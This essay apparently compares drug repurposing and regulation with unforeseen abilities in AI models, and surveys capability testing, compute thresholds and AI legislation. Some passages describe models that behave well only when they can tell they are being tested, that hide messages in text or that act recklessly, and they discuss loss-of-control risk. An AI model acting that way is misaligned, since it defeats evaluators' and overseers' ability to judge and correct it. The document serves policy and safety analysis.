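Repurposing means developing an existing drug for a new disease. *Unlocking Novel Therapeutic Potential of Angiotensin II Receptor Blockers* estimates that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years and roughly $1.8 billion to reach the market. A company that repurposes an existing drug already has much of the safety data.

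### Surprises in patients: sildenafil and thalidomide

Pfizer developed sildenafil in the late 1980s for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The drug relaxes blood vessels by blocking an enzyme called PDE5. Trials began in 1991. *The Potential Role of Sildenafil in Cancer Management through EPR Augmentation* reports that doses of 20 to 200 milligrams had only weak effects on the circulation. But healthy volunteers who took repeated doses reported erections.

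Pfizer soon had an explanation as well. According to *Established and emerging therapeutic uses of PDE type 5 inhibitors*, researchers had found in 1990 that nitric oxide triggers erections through the chemical pathway that sildenafil acts on. Trials for erectile dysfunction started in 1993, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug for it in 1998. PDE5 occurs in many tissues, and *Phosphodiesterase type 5 inhibitors* recounts that PDE5 inhibitors returned to treating the circulation nearly a decade after sildenafil's introduction. One such use is treating pulmonary hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. All these uses depend on PDE5, the intended target. Sildenafil can also have off-target effects because it is only partly selective between PDE5 and related enzymes, as *Repurposing drugs in oncology (ReDO)* notes.

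The West German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and it spread to more than 40 countries. Many women took it for morning sickness, although researchers had confirmed its safety only in rodents, according to *Thalidomide-Revisited*. In late 1961 two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, linked the drug to babies born with severely shortened limbs. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* reports that the drug had harmed some 10,000 children by the time companies withdrew it.

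Few of these children were American, because the FDA had doubted the manufacturer's evidence and delayed approval for a year. But Andrew Tutt (2017) points out in *An FDA for Algorithms* that the manufacturer had already handed out tens of thousands of doses. The law then let doctors try any drug on patients as long as they called it an experiment.

Thalidomide's first new use was found by chance. In 1965 a leprosy patient who had trouble sleeping took it, and the patient's skin inflammation, a complication of leprosy, improved (*Mechanism of action of lenalidomide in hematological malignancies*). The FDA approved it for this complication in 1998, with tight restrictions. Its use against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, came from laboratory research. In 1994 researchers showed that thalidomide slows the growth of new blood vessels, which suggested that it might work against cancer. By 1999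 there was evidence that it helped myeloma patients, and *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* dates the FDA's approval for that disease to 2006.

Doctors were using thalidomide long before researchers identified one of its main targets, a protein called cereblon, in 2010. The drug also continued to harm babies after its danger was known. *Teratogens* cites a registry that recorded 34 affected births in South America between the 1960s and the 1990s, 33 of them in Brazil and most to mothers who had taken the drug for leprosy.

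### New uses for familiar drugs: aspirin and dexamethasone

Aspirin had been on sale for about half a century when Laurence Craven, a general practitioner in California, noticed that people who took it for pain after dental work bled more. He suspected it might prevent the clots that cause heart attacks. *Dental Extraction Can Be Performed Safely in Patients on Aspirin Therapy* reports that he gave low doses to 400 patients between 1948 and 1950 and that none had a heart attack. *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference* adds that he later advised 8,000 people to take aspirin, and that he knew nothing of the platelet research then under way. Craven had no comparison group, so he could not tell how many heart attacks his patients would have had without the drug.

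Answering that took large trials. In 1974 the epidemiologist Peter Elwood tested aspirin on 1,239 people who had survived a heart attack. Fewer of those who took it died, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. *Redefining the Roles of Aspirin across the Spectrum of Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* describes two stronger trials. In 1983, among 1,266 American veterans with unstable angina, 5.0% of those given aspirin died or had a heart attack within 12 weeks, compared with 10.1% of those given a placebo. In 1988 a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks found that aspirin prevented 2.4 deaths per 100 patients.

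Researchers took months rather than decades to find a new use for dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US guidance advised against such steroids. *Review of Pharmacotherapy Trialed for Management of the Coronavirus Disease-19* traces this advice to experience with two related viruses, SARS and MERS. The RECOVERY trial, which ran in 176 British hospital organisations, tested several existing treatments at once. Between March and June 2020, it randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone.

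| Patients when they joined the trial | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Not receiving oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on a ventilator. It also lowered the risk of death by 18% for patients receiving oxygen without a ventilator, but did not help those who did not need oxygen. Researchers already knew how the drug affected inflammation and set out to learn whether that would help or harm patients, so the result did not come from chance or from doctors' observations. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* notes that eleven days before announcing this result, the same researchers had reported that hydroxychloroquine, a much-publicised malaria drug, did not work.

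The evidence had weaknesses. Doctors and patients knew who was receiving dexamethasone, and there was no placebo. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* counts six other randomised trials of steroids that found no difference in deaths, although researchers stopped those trials once RECOVERY had reported.

### The rules that grew up around this ignorance

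American drug law developed largely in response to disasters. The law of 1906 covered purity and labelling but let companies sell untested medicines. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a sweet-tasting liquid without checking whether the mixture was toxic, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The following year Congress required review before sale. After thalidomide, it also required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked.

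*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the system for testing and approving drugs. A company first tests a drug on animals, then in phase I on people without the disease to look for toxic effects, and in phases II and III on patients to find out whether it is safe and effective. The regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug for a stated use. Doctors may still prescribe it for other uses (off-label prescribing), so a new use can spread before anyone has tested it properly.

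Oversight of drugs continues after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. By the 3/n rule for failed tests, a side effect that none of 3,000 trial patients suffers could still affect up to 1 in 1,000 users. Regulators therefore collect reports of adverse events and can order more studies, change the label or remove the drug from sale. But Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies.

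### An FDA for algorithms

Tutt proposed that an agency like the FDA should approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone can sell them. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures were in place against misuse. He argued that learned algorithms are "unpredictable, almost by definition", and that without such an agency, the law would change only after a disaster, as it had with drugs. One of his examples was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, which answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Its engineers could suggest several reasons for the mistake but did not know which was right. Most of Tutt's examples had a definite job, such as driving a car. This kind of approval would be much harder to apply to a language model, which has no single intended use.

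Others have since drawn on different parts of drug regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws mainly on the FDA's rules for medical devices. A US advisory committee proposed a reporting system for AI incidents modelled on the one for adverse drug events. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that AI policy concentrates on risk and neglects whether systems work, while the FDA examines both safety and effectiveness. The Information Professionals Association's opinion piece *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* likens ordinary software testing to checking a drug for contaminants without testing its active ingredients.

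Claude Mythos Preview prompted the White House to take up the comparison with drugs. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that companies should release such models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The order that followed in June made government review voluntary. Also in June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the most advanced models to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and called for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse a release. Amodei preferred to base the rules on aviation regulation, and he complained that drug approval is too slow for the medicines AI will help to create.

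These writers mostly compare ways of regulating products. The comparison also extends to how people discover what a product can do:

| Drugs | AI models | Who draws the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on small groups before general sale | Trials of an algorithm's effects before release | Information Professionals Association |
| Approval for a stated use | Approval for an intended use | Tutt |
| Reports of adverse events | Reports of AI incidents | US advisory committee, cited by Carpenter and Ezell |
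| Removal from sale | Reversing a model's release | Amodei |
| Off-label prescribing | Uses that the developer never tested | Author's own |
| Repurposing an approved drug | Eliciting a latent capability | Author's own |
| Craven's observation, decades before large trials | AI Dungeon players' step-by-step prompts, 18 months before academic tests | Author's own |
| Tumour size as a stand-in for survival | Benchmark scores as a stand-in for real harm | Author's own |

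Some critics oppose approval before release whether or not the analogy holds. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, regards models as information products, closer to publishing than to medicine, and warns that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a safety test must also count the benefits lost through delay. Commenters on *Lessons from the FDA for AI* similarly complained that admirers of the FDA ignore the harm it does by slowing new drugs. This is a reasonable objection to copying the FDA, but it concerns the harms of caution rather than whether testers can know what a model will do.

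### Where the comparison fails

Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are "bounded and measurable", while a model's behaviour depends on an almost endless range of inputs. The history of drugs supports only part of this argument. Nobody had measured thalidomide's risks when it went on sale. Aspirin was the same molecule in 1988 as in 1900, but by 1988 doctors had learned that it could prevent deaths from heart attacks. A trained model's parameters also stay the same until someone changes them.

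The stronger objection is that people can easily change a model or the software around it. Fine-tuning and agent software both alter the risk, so Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a regulator could easily define what counts as a new product, or tell whether an incident with one version is relevant to another. Chemists also modify drugs, as when they altered thalidomide to make the cancer drug lenalidomide, but the result is a separate drug that needs its own trials. By contrast, the Naptime project's agent software made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting memory flaws without changing the model.

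Human biology also limits what a drug can do. Carpenter and Ezell observe that regulators usually know where to look for harm, because doctors have spent decades studying how drugs damage the liver or the heart. Users can ask a language model about any subject, and a malicious user, unlike a patient's body, can deliberately search for harmful responses by rewording a request until it works.

Developers can recall models that run only on computers they control, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 it cut off all customers' access to both models after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, and Fable returned with stricter safeguards. In 1937 the FDA could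 track down and destroy the remaining bottles of a poisonous medicine, but nobody can do that with copies of a model whose parameters are public. Carpenter and Ezell point out that even an unreleased model can be dangerous, because someone could steal and use it, whereas an abandoned drug on a shelf poses little risk.

Drug trials also have agreed endpoints, the outcomes that researchers choose in advance to judge a treatment. RECOVERY's endpoint was death within 28 days. Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI are the lack of well-defined risks to measure and the difficulty of enforcing the rules. After Fable's return, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes approval before release, complained that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. It considered this informal vetting worse than a formal system,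 which would at least require reasons and allow appeals.

A model's abilities are in one respect easier to establish than a drug's effects. A patient who recovers after taking a pill might have recovered anyway, which is why Craven's 400 patients proved so little, but a single working exploit shows that a model can write one. However, a regulator needs to know how much harm would follow if the public had the model, and a test score is only a stand-in for that. Drug regulators also use stand-ins, such as tumour growth in cancer trials, and still argue about how well they predict survival. But they can check them against later deaths among patients who did and did not receive the drug, whereas releasing a model to everyone at once leaves no untreated group to compare.

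## How unforeseen abilities changed thinking about control

People who wrote rules for AI long assumed that a builder can list what a system does and restrict it accordingly. This works for a program that only scores loan applications, which a regulator can govern with rules about lending. Bowman points out that frameworks in AI policy and ethics often expect a system to follow its developers' intentions, or the statistics of its training data, more closely than large language models do.

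AI Dungeon's makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but Ganguli and colleagues note that players could steer the game to any topic and so use GPT-3's full range of abilities. A rule about games would have applied to AI Dungeon without addressing most of what people could do with it.

### Emergence and homogenisation

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term "foundation models" for models like GPT-3, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They describe the history of AI as one of increasing emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a system's behaviour comes from training, without anyone explicitly building it in. Homogenisation means that more and more applications share the same methods, and eventually the same model.

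| Stage | What training now supplies | What applications share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to do a task | The learning algorithm |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | Which features of the input matter | The design of the network |
| Foundation models, from about 2018 | Some abilities, such as learning from examples in a prompt | The model itself |

Bommasani and colleagues worry that every product built on a foundation model inherits abilities and flaws that nobody fully knows. Suppose five employers use separate hiring programs, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the mistakes are independent, all five programs will reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If all five employers use the same model, it could be one in ten. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested a version of this worry and found that sharing training data appeared to make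 systems fail the same people more often.

This definition of emergence covers any behaviour that comes from training, including behaviour that developers wanted and expected, so emergence alone is no reason for alarm. The worry applies to the smaller set of abilities that developers did not expect or have not noticed.

Bommasani and colleagues found it easier to judge a specific system with specific users than a model that people might adapt to unforeseen uses. They recommended releasing models to a gradually growing share of users and documenting how each model performs on a representative set of possible uses. They also warned against relying on audits that begin only after developers have settled the design and released the product.

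### From more searching to limits on release

Ganguli and colleagues proposed ways to get more people searching for unforeseen abilities. One was red teaming, in which testers try to make a system cause harm so that its developer can respond before release. They also suggested combining fixed tests with long conversations between people and models, paying outsiders who find repeatable ways to break a system, and developing software that searches across prompts for new abilities.

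Ganguli and colleagues also called for publicly funded computing so that academics could study large models without depending on companies. Training a model like GPT-3 cost roughly $1 million to $10 million, far less than the $5 billion it cost to build the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. They accepted that letting more people train large models could add to the risks, but thought the increase would be small because academics have less reason to sell what they build.

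A year later, Bowman argued that no known test or analysis can rule out surprises like GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning, so developers decide whether to release a model without knowing everything it can do. They also have little control over which abilities it acquires. GPT-4 initially had abilities that OpenAI did not want and spent considerable effort trying to remove, such as teaching laypeople to prepare biological weapons. Bowman thinks developers have more control over the values a model expresses, which concern how it tends to behave, though their methods cannot guarantee good behaviour in every situation.

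In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues responded to this uncertainty by proposing that developers test whether a model can cause extreme harm and, separately, whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. Extreme harm meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their list of dangerous abilities includes carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring weapons and telling a test from real use. They argued that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm if someone misused it, even if it seems well behaved.

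Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers test smaller models before training a larger one, keep testing during training and after release, and delay or stop training if the results are worrying enough. They acknowledge that tests can miss abilities and that a good result may make people overconfident. If the tests are published, someone could also use the questions to train a model in the dangerous skill.

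Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave the difficulty a name, the "unexpected capabilities problem". Two others make it worse. Safeguards on a released model may fail, and the model or its abilities may spread beyond the developer's control. Rules for hospitals or power stations would not catch a dangerous ability that anyone with an internet connection could use, so Anderljung and colleagues proposed restrictions based on the model itself:

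| What testing finds | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Severe harm is extremely unlikely, even with later improvements | Release without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk, but considerable uncertainty | Keep the parameters from high-risk groups and watch closely, for perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | Add strong safeguards, such as checking users' identities and limiting fine-tuning |
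| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | Do not release the model; protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

Developers would repeat a lighter version of the assessment every few months and be ready to withdraw a model quickly.

### The argument step by step

Together, these works support an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers do not know all of a model's abilities when they release it.
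2. Some of the abilities they do not know about may be dangerous.
3. A release may be impossible to reverse.
4. Therefore, control must include searching for abilities, widening access in stages and watching what happens after release.

There is strong evidence that developers do not know everything their models can do, but this matters only if the unknown abilities are important, as step-by-step reasoning clearly was. Developers can also be unsure about an ability they are looking for. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

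It is harder to show that unknown abilities are dangerous. GPT-4's knowledge of weapons and Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking show that dangerous abilities can appear without developers aiming for them, but in both cases the developer found out before public release. Step-by-step reasoning went unnoticed until after release, but was not dangerous in itself. GPT-4 Turbo comes closest to being a case of a dangerous ability found after release, since it was already on sale when the Naptime project's software greatly raised its score at exploiting memory flaws, though only in a test. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that released models did not yet seem capable of severe harm. They count an ability as dangerous only if it significantly increases risk compared with what people could do without the model.

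The way a model is released determines whether its developer can withdraw it. Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 because it controlled the computers that ran the model. Meta could not withdraw LLaMA, a language model whose parameters it gave to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted the parameters on several websites. Even a model that never leaves its developer's computers can help others catch up. Anderljung and colleagues describe how Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. Withdrawing a model also does not undo harm that people have already done with it.

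The conclusion follows reasonably well, but its three measures conflict with each other. Staged access limits the damage from an unknown ability, but it reduces the number of people who might discover it. Suppose one user in 100,000 would stumble on a particular ability. If users act independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 1% with 1,000 users, 63% with 100,000, and over 99.99% with a million. Skilled testers should do better, but a small trial that finds no dangerous abilities is weak evidence that a model has no rare ones.

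How much developers learn by watching for new abilities depends on where they look. In the 12 months after it announced GPT-3, OpenAI could have learned of the model's step-by-step reasoning from players' forums, but not from academic measurements, which came later.

Developers may also restrict a model because of what they already know it can do. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, contrasts Mythos Preview with GPT-2, whose full release OpenAI delayed as a general precaution because it did not know what the model could do. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of an ability it had measured. Two months later, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), it released Fable, a version with safeguards, to the public. With a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low".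 It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Some writers think these measures start too late. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) argued that many proposed rules ignore the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) want policymakers to treat Mythos Preview as a warning about loss of control as well as misuse. The reckless actions that Anthropic's staff saw in early versions support their view, since limiting public access does not protect a developer from its own model. Shevlane and colleagues had already suggested testing models before staff use them, and their first line of defence was to avoid training dangerous models.

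### Does safety depend on the model or on its use?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers cannot make AI safe by changing the model alone. They compare trying to do so to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, may read like any other work email. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

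Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biology and disinformation. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They therefore want most defences to sit outside the model, as email filters do. They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

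In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures do belong in the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, so a blanket rule is unhelpful. Anderljung and colleagues, who had worked with O'Keefe, had already accepted that risk often depends on context. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) also combines concern about unexpected abilities with the view that harm depends on context.

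*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes supplying some of the missing context by checking who a user is. A developer could confirm, for example, that a person works at a research institute, and then answer questions it would refuse from a stranger. Verified credentials are harder to fake than a claim typed into a prompt. But the check works only while the developer controls access, since anyone with a copy of the parameters can skip it.

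Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against the hope of training a model to refuse every harmful request, but much weaker against searching for abilities, which they support. They want red teams to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, such as automating a whole cyberattack, so that others can prepare defences. They disagree with Shevlane and colleagues, however, about whether a worrying result should lead a developer to hold a model back.

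"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes assessing openly released models by marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. In 2024 it concluded that these models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. That conclusion was about the models of the time, and Mythos Preview's working exploits are a good reason to repeat the comparison for each new generation.

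### Does talk of emergence excuse developers?

If abilities simply "emerge", a company may not seem responsible for them. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc (2023) about that year's AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain called the assumptions behind the focus on "frontier" models faulty and dangerous. It likened the summit to "safety washing", or using talk of safety to look responsible. The suspicion persisted in 2026, when Stratechery expressed sympathy with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings about its own models as marketing.

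Shevlane's and Anderljung's papers share seven authors, so they are not independent, and both had authors at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about their argument. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn that regulation could favour large companies, and that officials who rely on industry expertise may adopt the industry's point of view.

Unforeseen abilities add to developers' duties and do not excuse developers from responsibility. "Emergent" describes how a model acquired an ability, but people still chose the model's data, trained it and released it. A company that knows its tests are incomplete and releases a model anyway is taking a risk on other people's behalf.

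A company may have an incentive not to find out what harm its model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer who proves its model can help hackers, and cannot prevent this, must admit to releasing it despite knowing the risk. They therefore want outsiders without this incentive to lead red teaming. They also think that since developers profit from beneficial use, they should bear some of the costs of misuse, but in 2024 the two saw no legal way to make developers do so.

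### Could developers foresee abilities from the data?

Another objection is that developers choose the training data and would know what to expect if they examined it carefully. The overlooked translations in PaLM's training text support this view, as do Rogers and Luccioni's doubts about "emergent" abilities. An ability that the developer could have foreseen may surprise outsiders who cannot see the data.

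Holtzman and colleagues show why training data alone is an unreliable guide to what a model will do. They sort behaviours by whether they appear in the training data, in the model's output or in both. GPT-2's summaries after "TL;DR" appear in both, so someone reading the data might have predicted them. Some translation models occasionally return an empty answer, a behaviour that does not seem to come directly from the data. Long, consistent stories were common in the data, but models in 2023 could not yet write them. Training examples can even have the opposite of the expected effect. Bowman cites research in which showing a model more unwanted behaviour during pretraining made it easier to train the model to avoid that behaviour later.

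*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends three layers of control, because each can fail. Developers can choose the training data, change the trained model, and place safeguards around it. According to the paper, control through data is limited because the same knowledge can serve good and bad purposes, and because a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful ability. For example, a developer could remove every guide to writing exploits and still train a model that works out how to write them from ordinary programming.

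Inspecting the data should therefore help developers learn some, but not all, of what a model can do. This is a good argument for letting outside researchers see the data, but the reasons for testing models still apply.

### A science of observed behaviour

Holtzman and colleagues want researchers to study models as biologists study animals, starting by describing their behavior. They imagine a "Newformer", a model with a new design that beats all others on most benchmarks. Its data is public, but training it is too expensive for anyone to repeat, and smaller versions behave differently. Benchmark scores would show that it was better, but not what it did differently, and tools made for older designs might not work on it.

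They define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input, such as whether the text will get stuck repeating itself. A good rule is short and removes a lot of uncertainty. They look for the rule B that minimises

(length of B) + α × H(output | B)

where H is the average uncertainty that remains about the output once B has made its prediction, and α sets how much that uncertainty counts. Suppose that α is 1,000 and a rule takes 200 bits to write down. If it removes one bit of uncertainty per answer, the total falls by 800, so the rule is worth having. A complete copy of the model would predict everything but explain nothing.

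Such rules could also help researchers find unknown abilities. If they noticed that a model could hide messages in its text, they could test for this in poems, computer code and every other task they already use, instead of writing a single new benchmark.

Holtzman and colleagues argue that models are easier to study than brains or societies because researchers can repeat an experiment as often as they like without observation affecting the result. But Shevlane and colleagues warn that a model might behave well only when it can tell it is being tested, so they recommend examining its internal workings too.

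The two groups also need different things from developers. Holtzman and colleagues consider openly available models necessary for their science, while Anderljung and colleagues would keep the parameters of potentially dangerous models private until release is shown to be safe. Shevlane and colleagues propose giving outside researchers access through the developer's own computers. This keeps the parameters private, but the developer decides who may look for abilities it has missed, and how closely.

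## Rules and company practices built on testing after training

Lawmakers and companies cannot forbid an ability that nobody has thought of, so they base developers' duties on things they can measure. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on extra duties. The developer knows before training whether a model will exceed it. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards once testing shows a model has reached it.

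### Counting compute before training

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and could cause harm on a large scale. A developer can estimate the figure in advance with a rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues' work on scaling laws:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. This took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross it, even if training hasn't ended.

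The main criticism of compute thresholds is that compute is a poor proxy for ability. DeepMind spent about the same compute on Gopher and Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Improvements after training make compute an even worse proxy, because the methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed add little to the total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then spends another 1% on fine-tuning that improves performance on some dangerous task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The total rises only to 4.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold, but on that task the model performs like one trained with twice the threshold amount. Training methods also improve, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

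Compute still has advantages as a first filter. It spares small developers the cost of heavy testing, and measuring it doesn't depend on choosing good prompts. The Act also treats the figure as a presumption. A developer may argue that a model above the line poses no such risk, and the Commission may add a model below the line for other reasons, including what it can do. But the Commission can add a model because of an ability only if someone has noticed that ability.

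### Waiting for a test result

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses capability thresholds. If a model reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI had already warned that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In September 2026, after further tests, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the finding obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards.

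For a capability threshold to work, somebody must have written one for the ability in question, the tests must bring the ability out, and the company must act on the result. Applying both devices to earlier surprises shows how they can fail:

| Surprise | Compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Players find that GPT-3 can reason in steps | GPT-3 falls far below it | Testers miss the ability unless they ask for the working |
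| New agent software makes GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting memory flaws | The count stays the same | Works only if the developer tests again with the new software |
| Astra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity | Would prompt testing if the model is above the line, without predicting the result | Works, because OpenAI had a threshold and a test for it |

A company can depend less on its tests by treating an uncertain result as a positive one. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk. Anthropic similarly applied strong safeguards to Claude Mythos Preview, although it found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Safeguards applied this way may also block harmless work.

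OpenAI has since suggested a measure that falls between compute and ability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on the site ai-today.org, the company wants developers to agree on a series of thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate. One of the yardsticks would be perplexity, which is calculated from the loss L:

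perplexity = eᴸ

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, raising training compute from 1 to 100 petaflop-days lowers perplexity from about 14 to about 8. Perplexity, like loss, is easier to forecast than abilities are, and unlike compute, it reflects improvements in training. But a new skill may barely change perplexity, which is also a weakness of loss. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests and has not set an exact threshold.

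### The EU's code and California's law

European and Californian lawmakers use compute to decide which developers have duties, then require those developers to write and apply their own capability thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on this approach, in which developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

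In the EU, developers of models above the threshold must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the law.

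Under the code's safety chapter, signatories agree to test for four named kinds of risk and to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. They also agree to try seriously to elicit a model's abilities, matching what misusers could realistically achieve. After release, they must keep monitoring the model and make a first report of any serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

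The four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet such laws, estimates the likelihood and severity of the first three. OpenAI says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation, even though it has a duty to test for it.

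California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess their capability thresholds. They must also publish a report with each new model and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. After a critical safety incident, a developer has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger.

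SB 53 does not set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model. A company that writes a weak framework and follows it has complied. If the company significantly changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This lets outsiders see when a company loosens a threshold, but the law does not prevent the change.

### Three bills in Congress

The announcement of Mythos Preview changed the debate in Washington. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the White House had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. The first major federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years and set up a voluntary federal testing programme (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock called it the best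 federal framework so far but thought overriding the states would make it do more harm than good.

By December 2026 three stronger proposals had replaced it at the centre of the debate, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

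| Proposal | Who tests | Power over release | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | In effect, a licence for each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Binding standards, liability for unintended actions, limits on the pace of progress |

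The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before company staff use them, as well as before release. It would also let the government require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on inputs such as compute. Limits on inputs are easier to enforce because a regulator can check them without knowing what a model can do.

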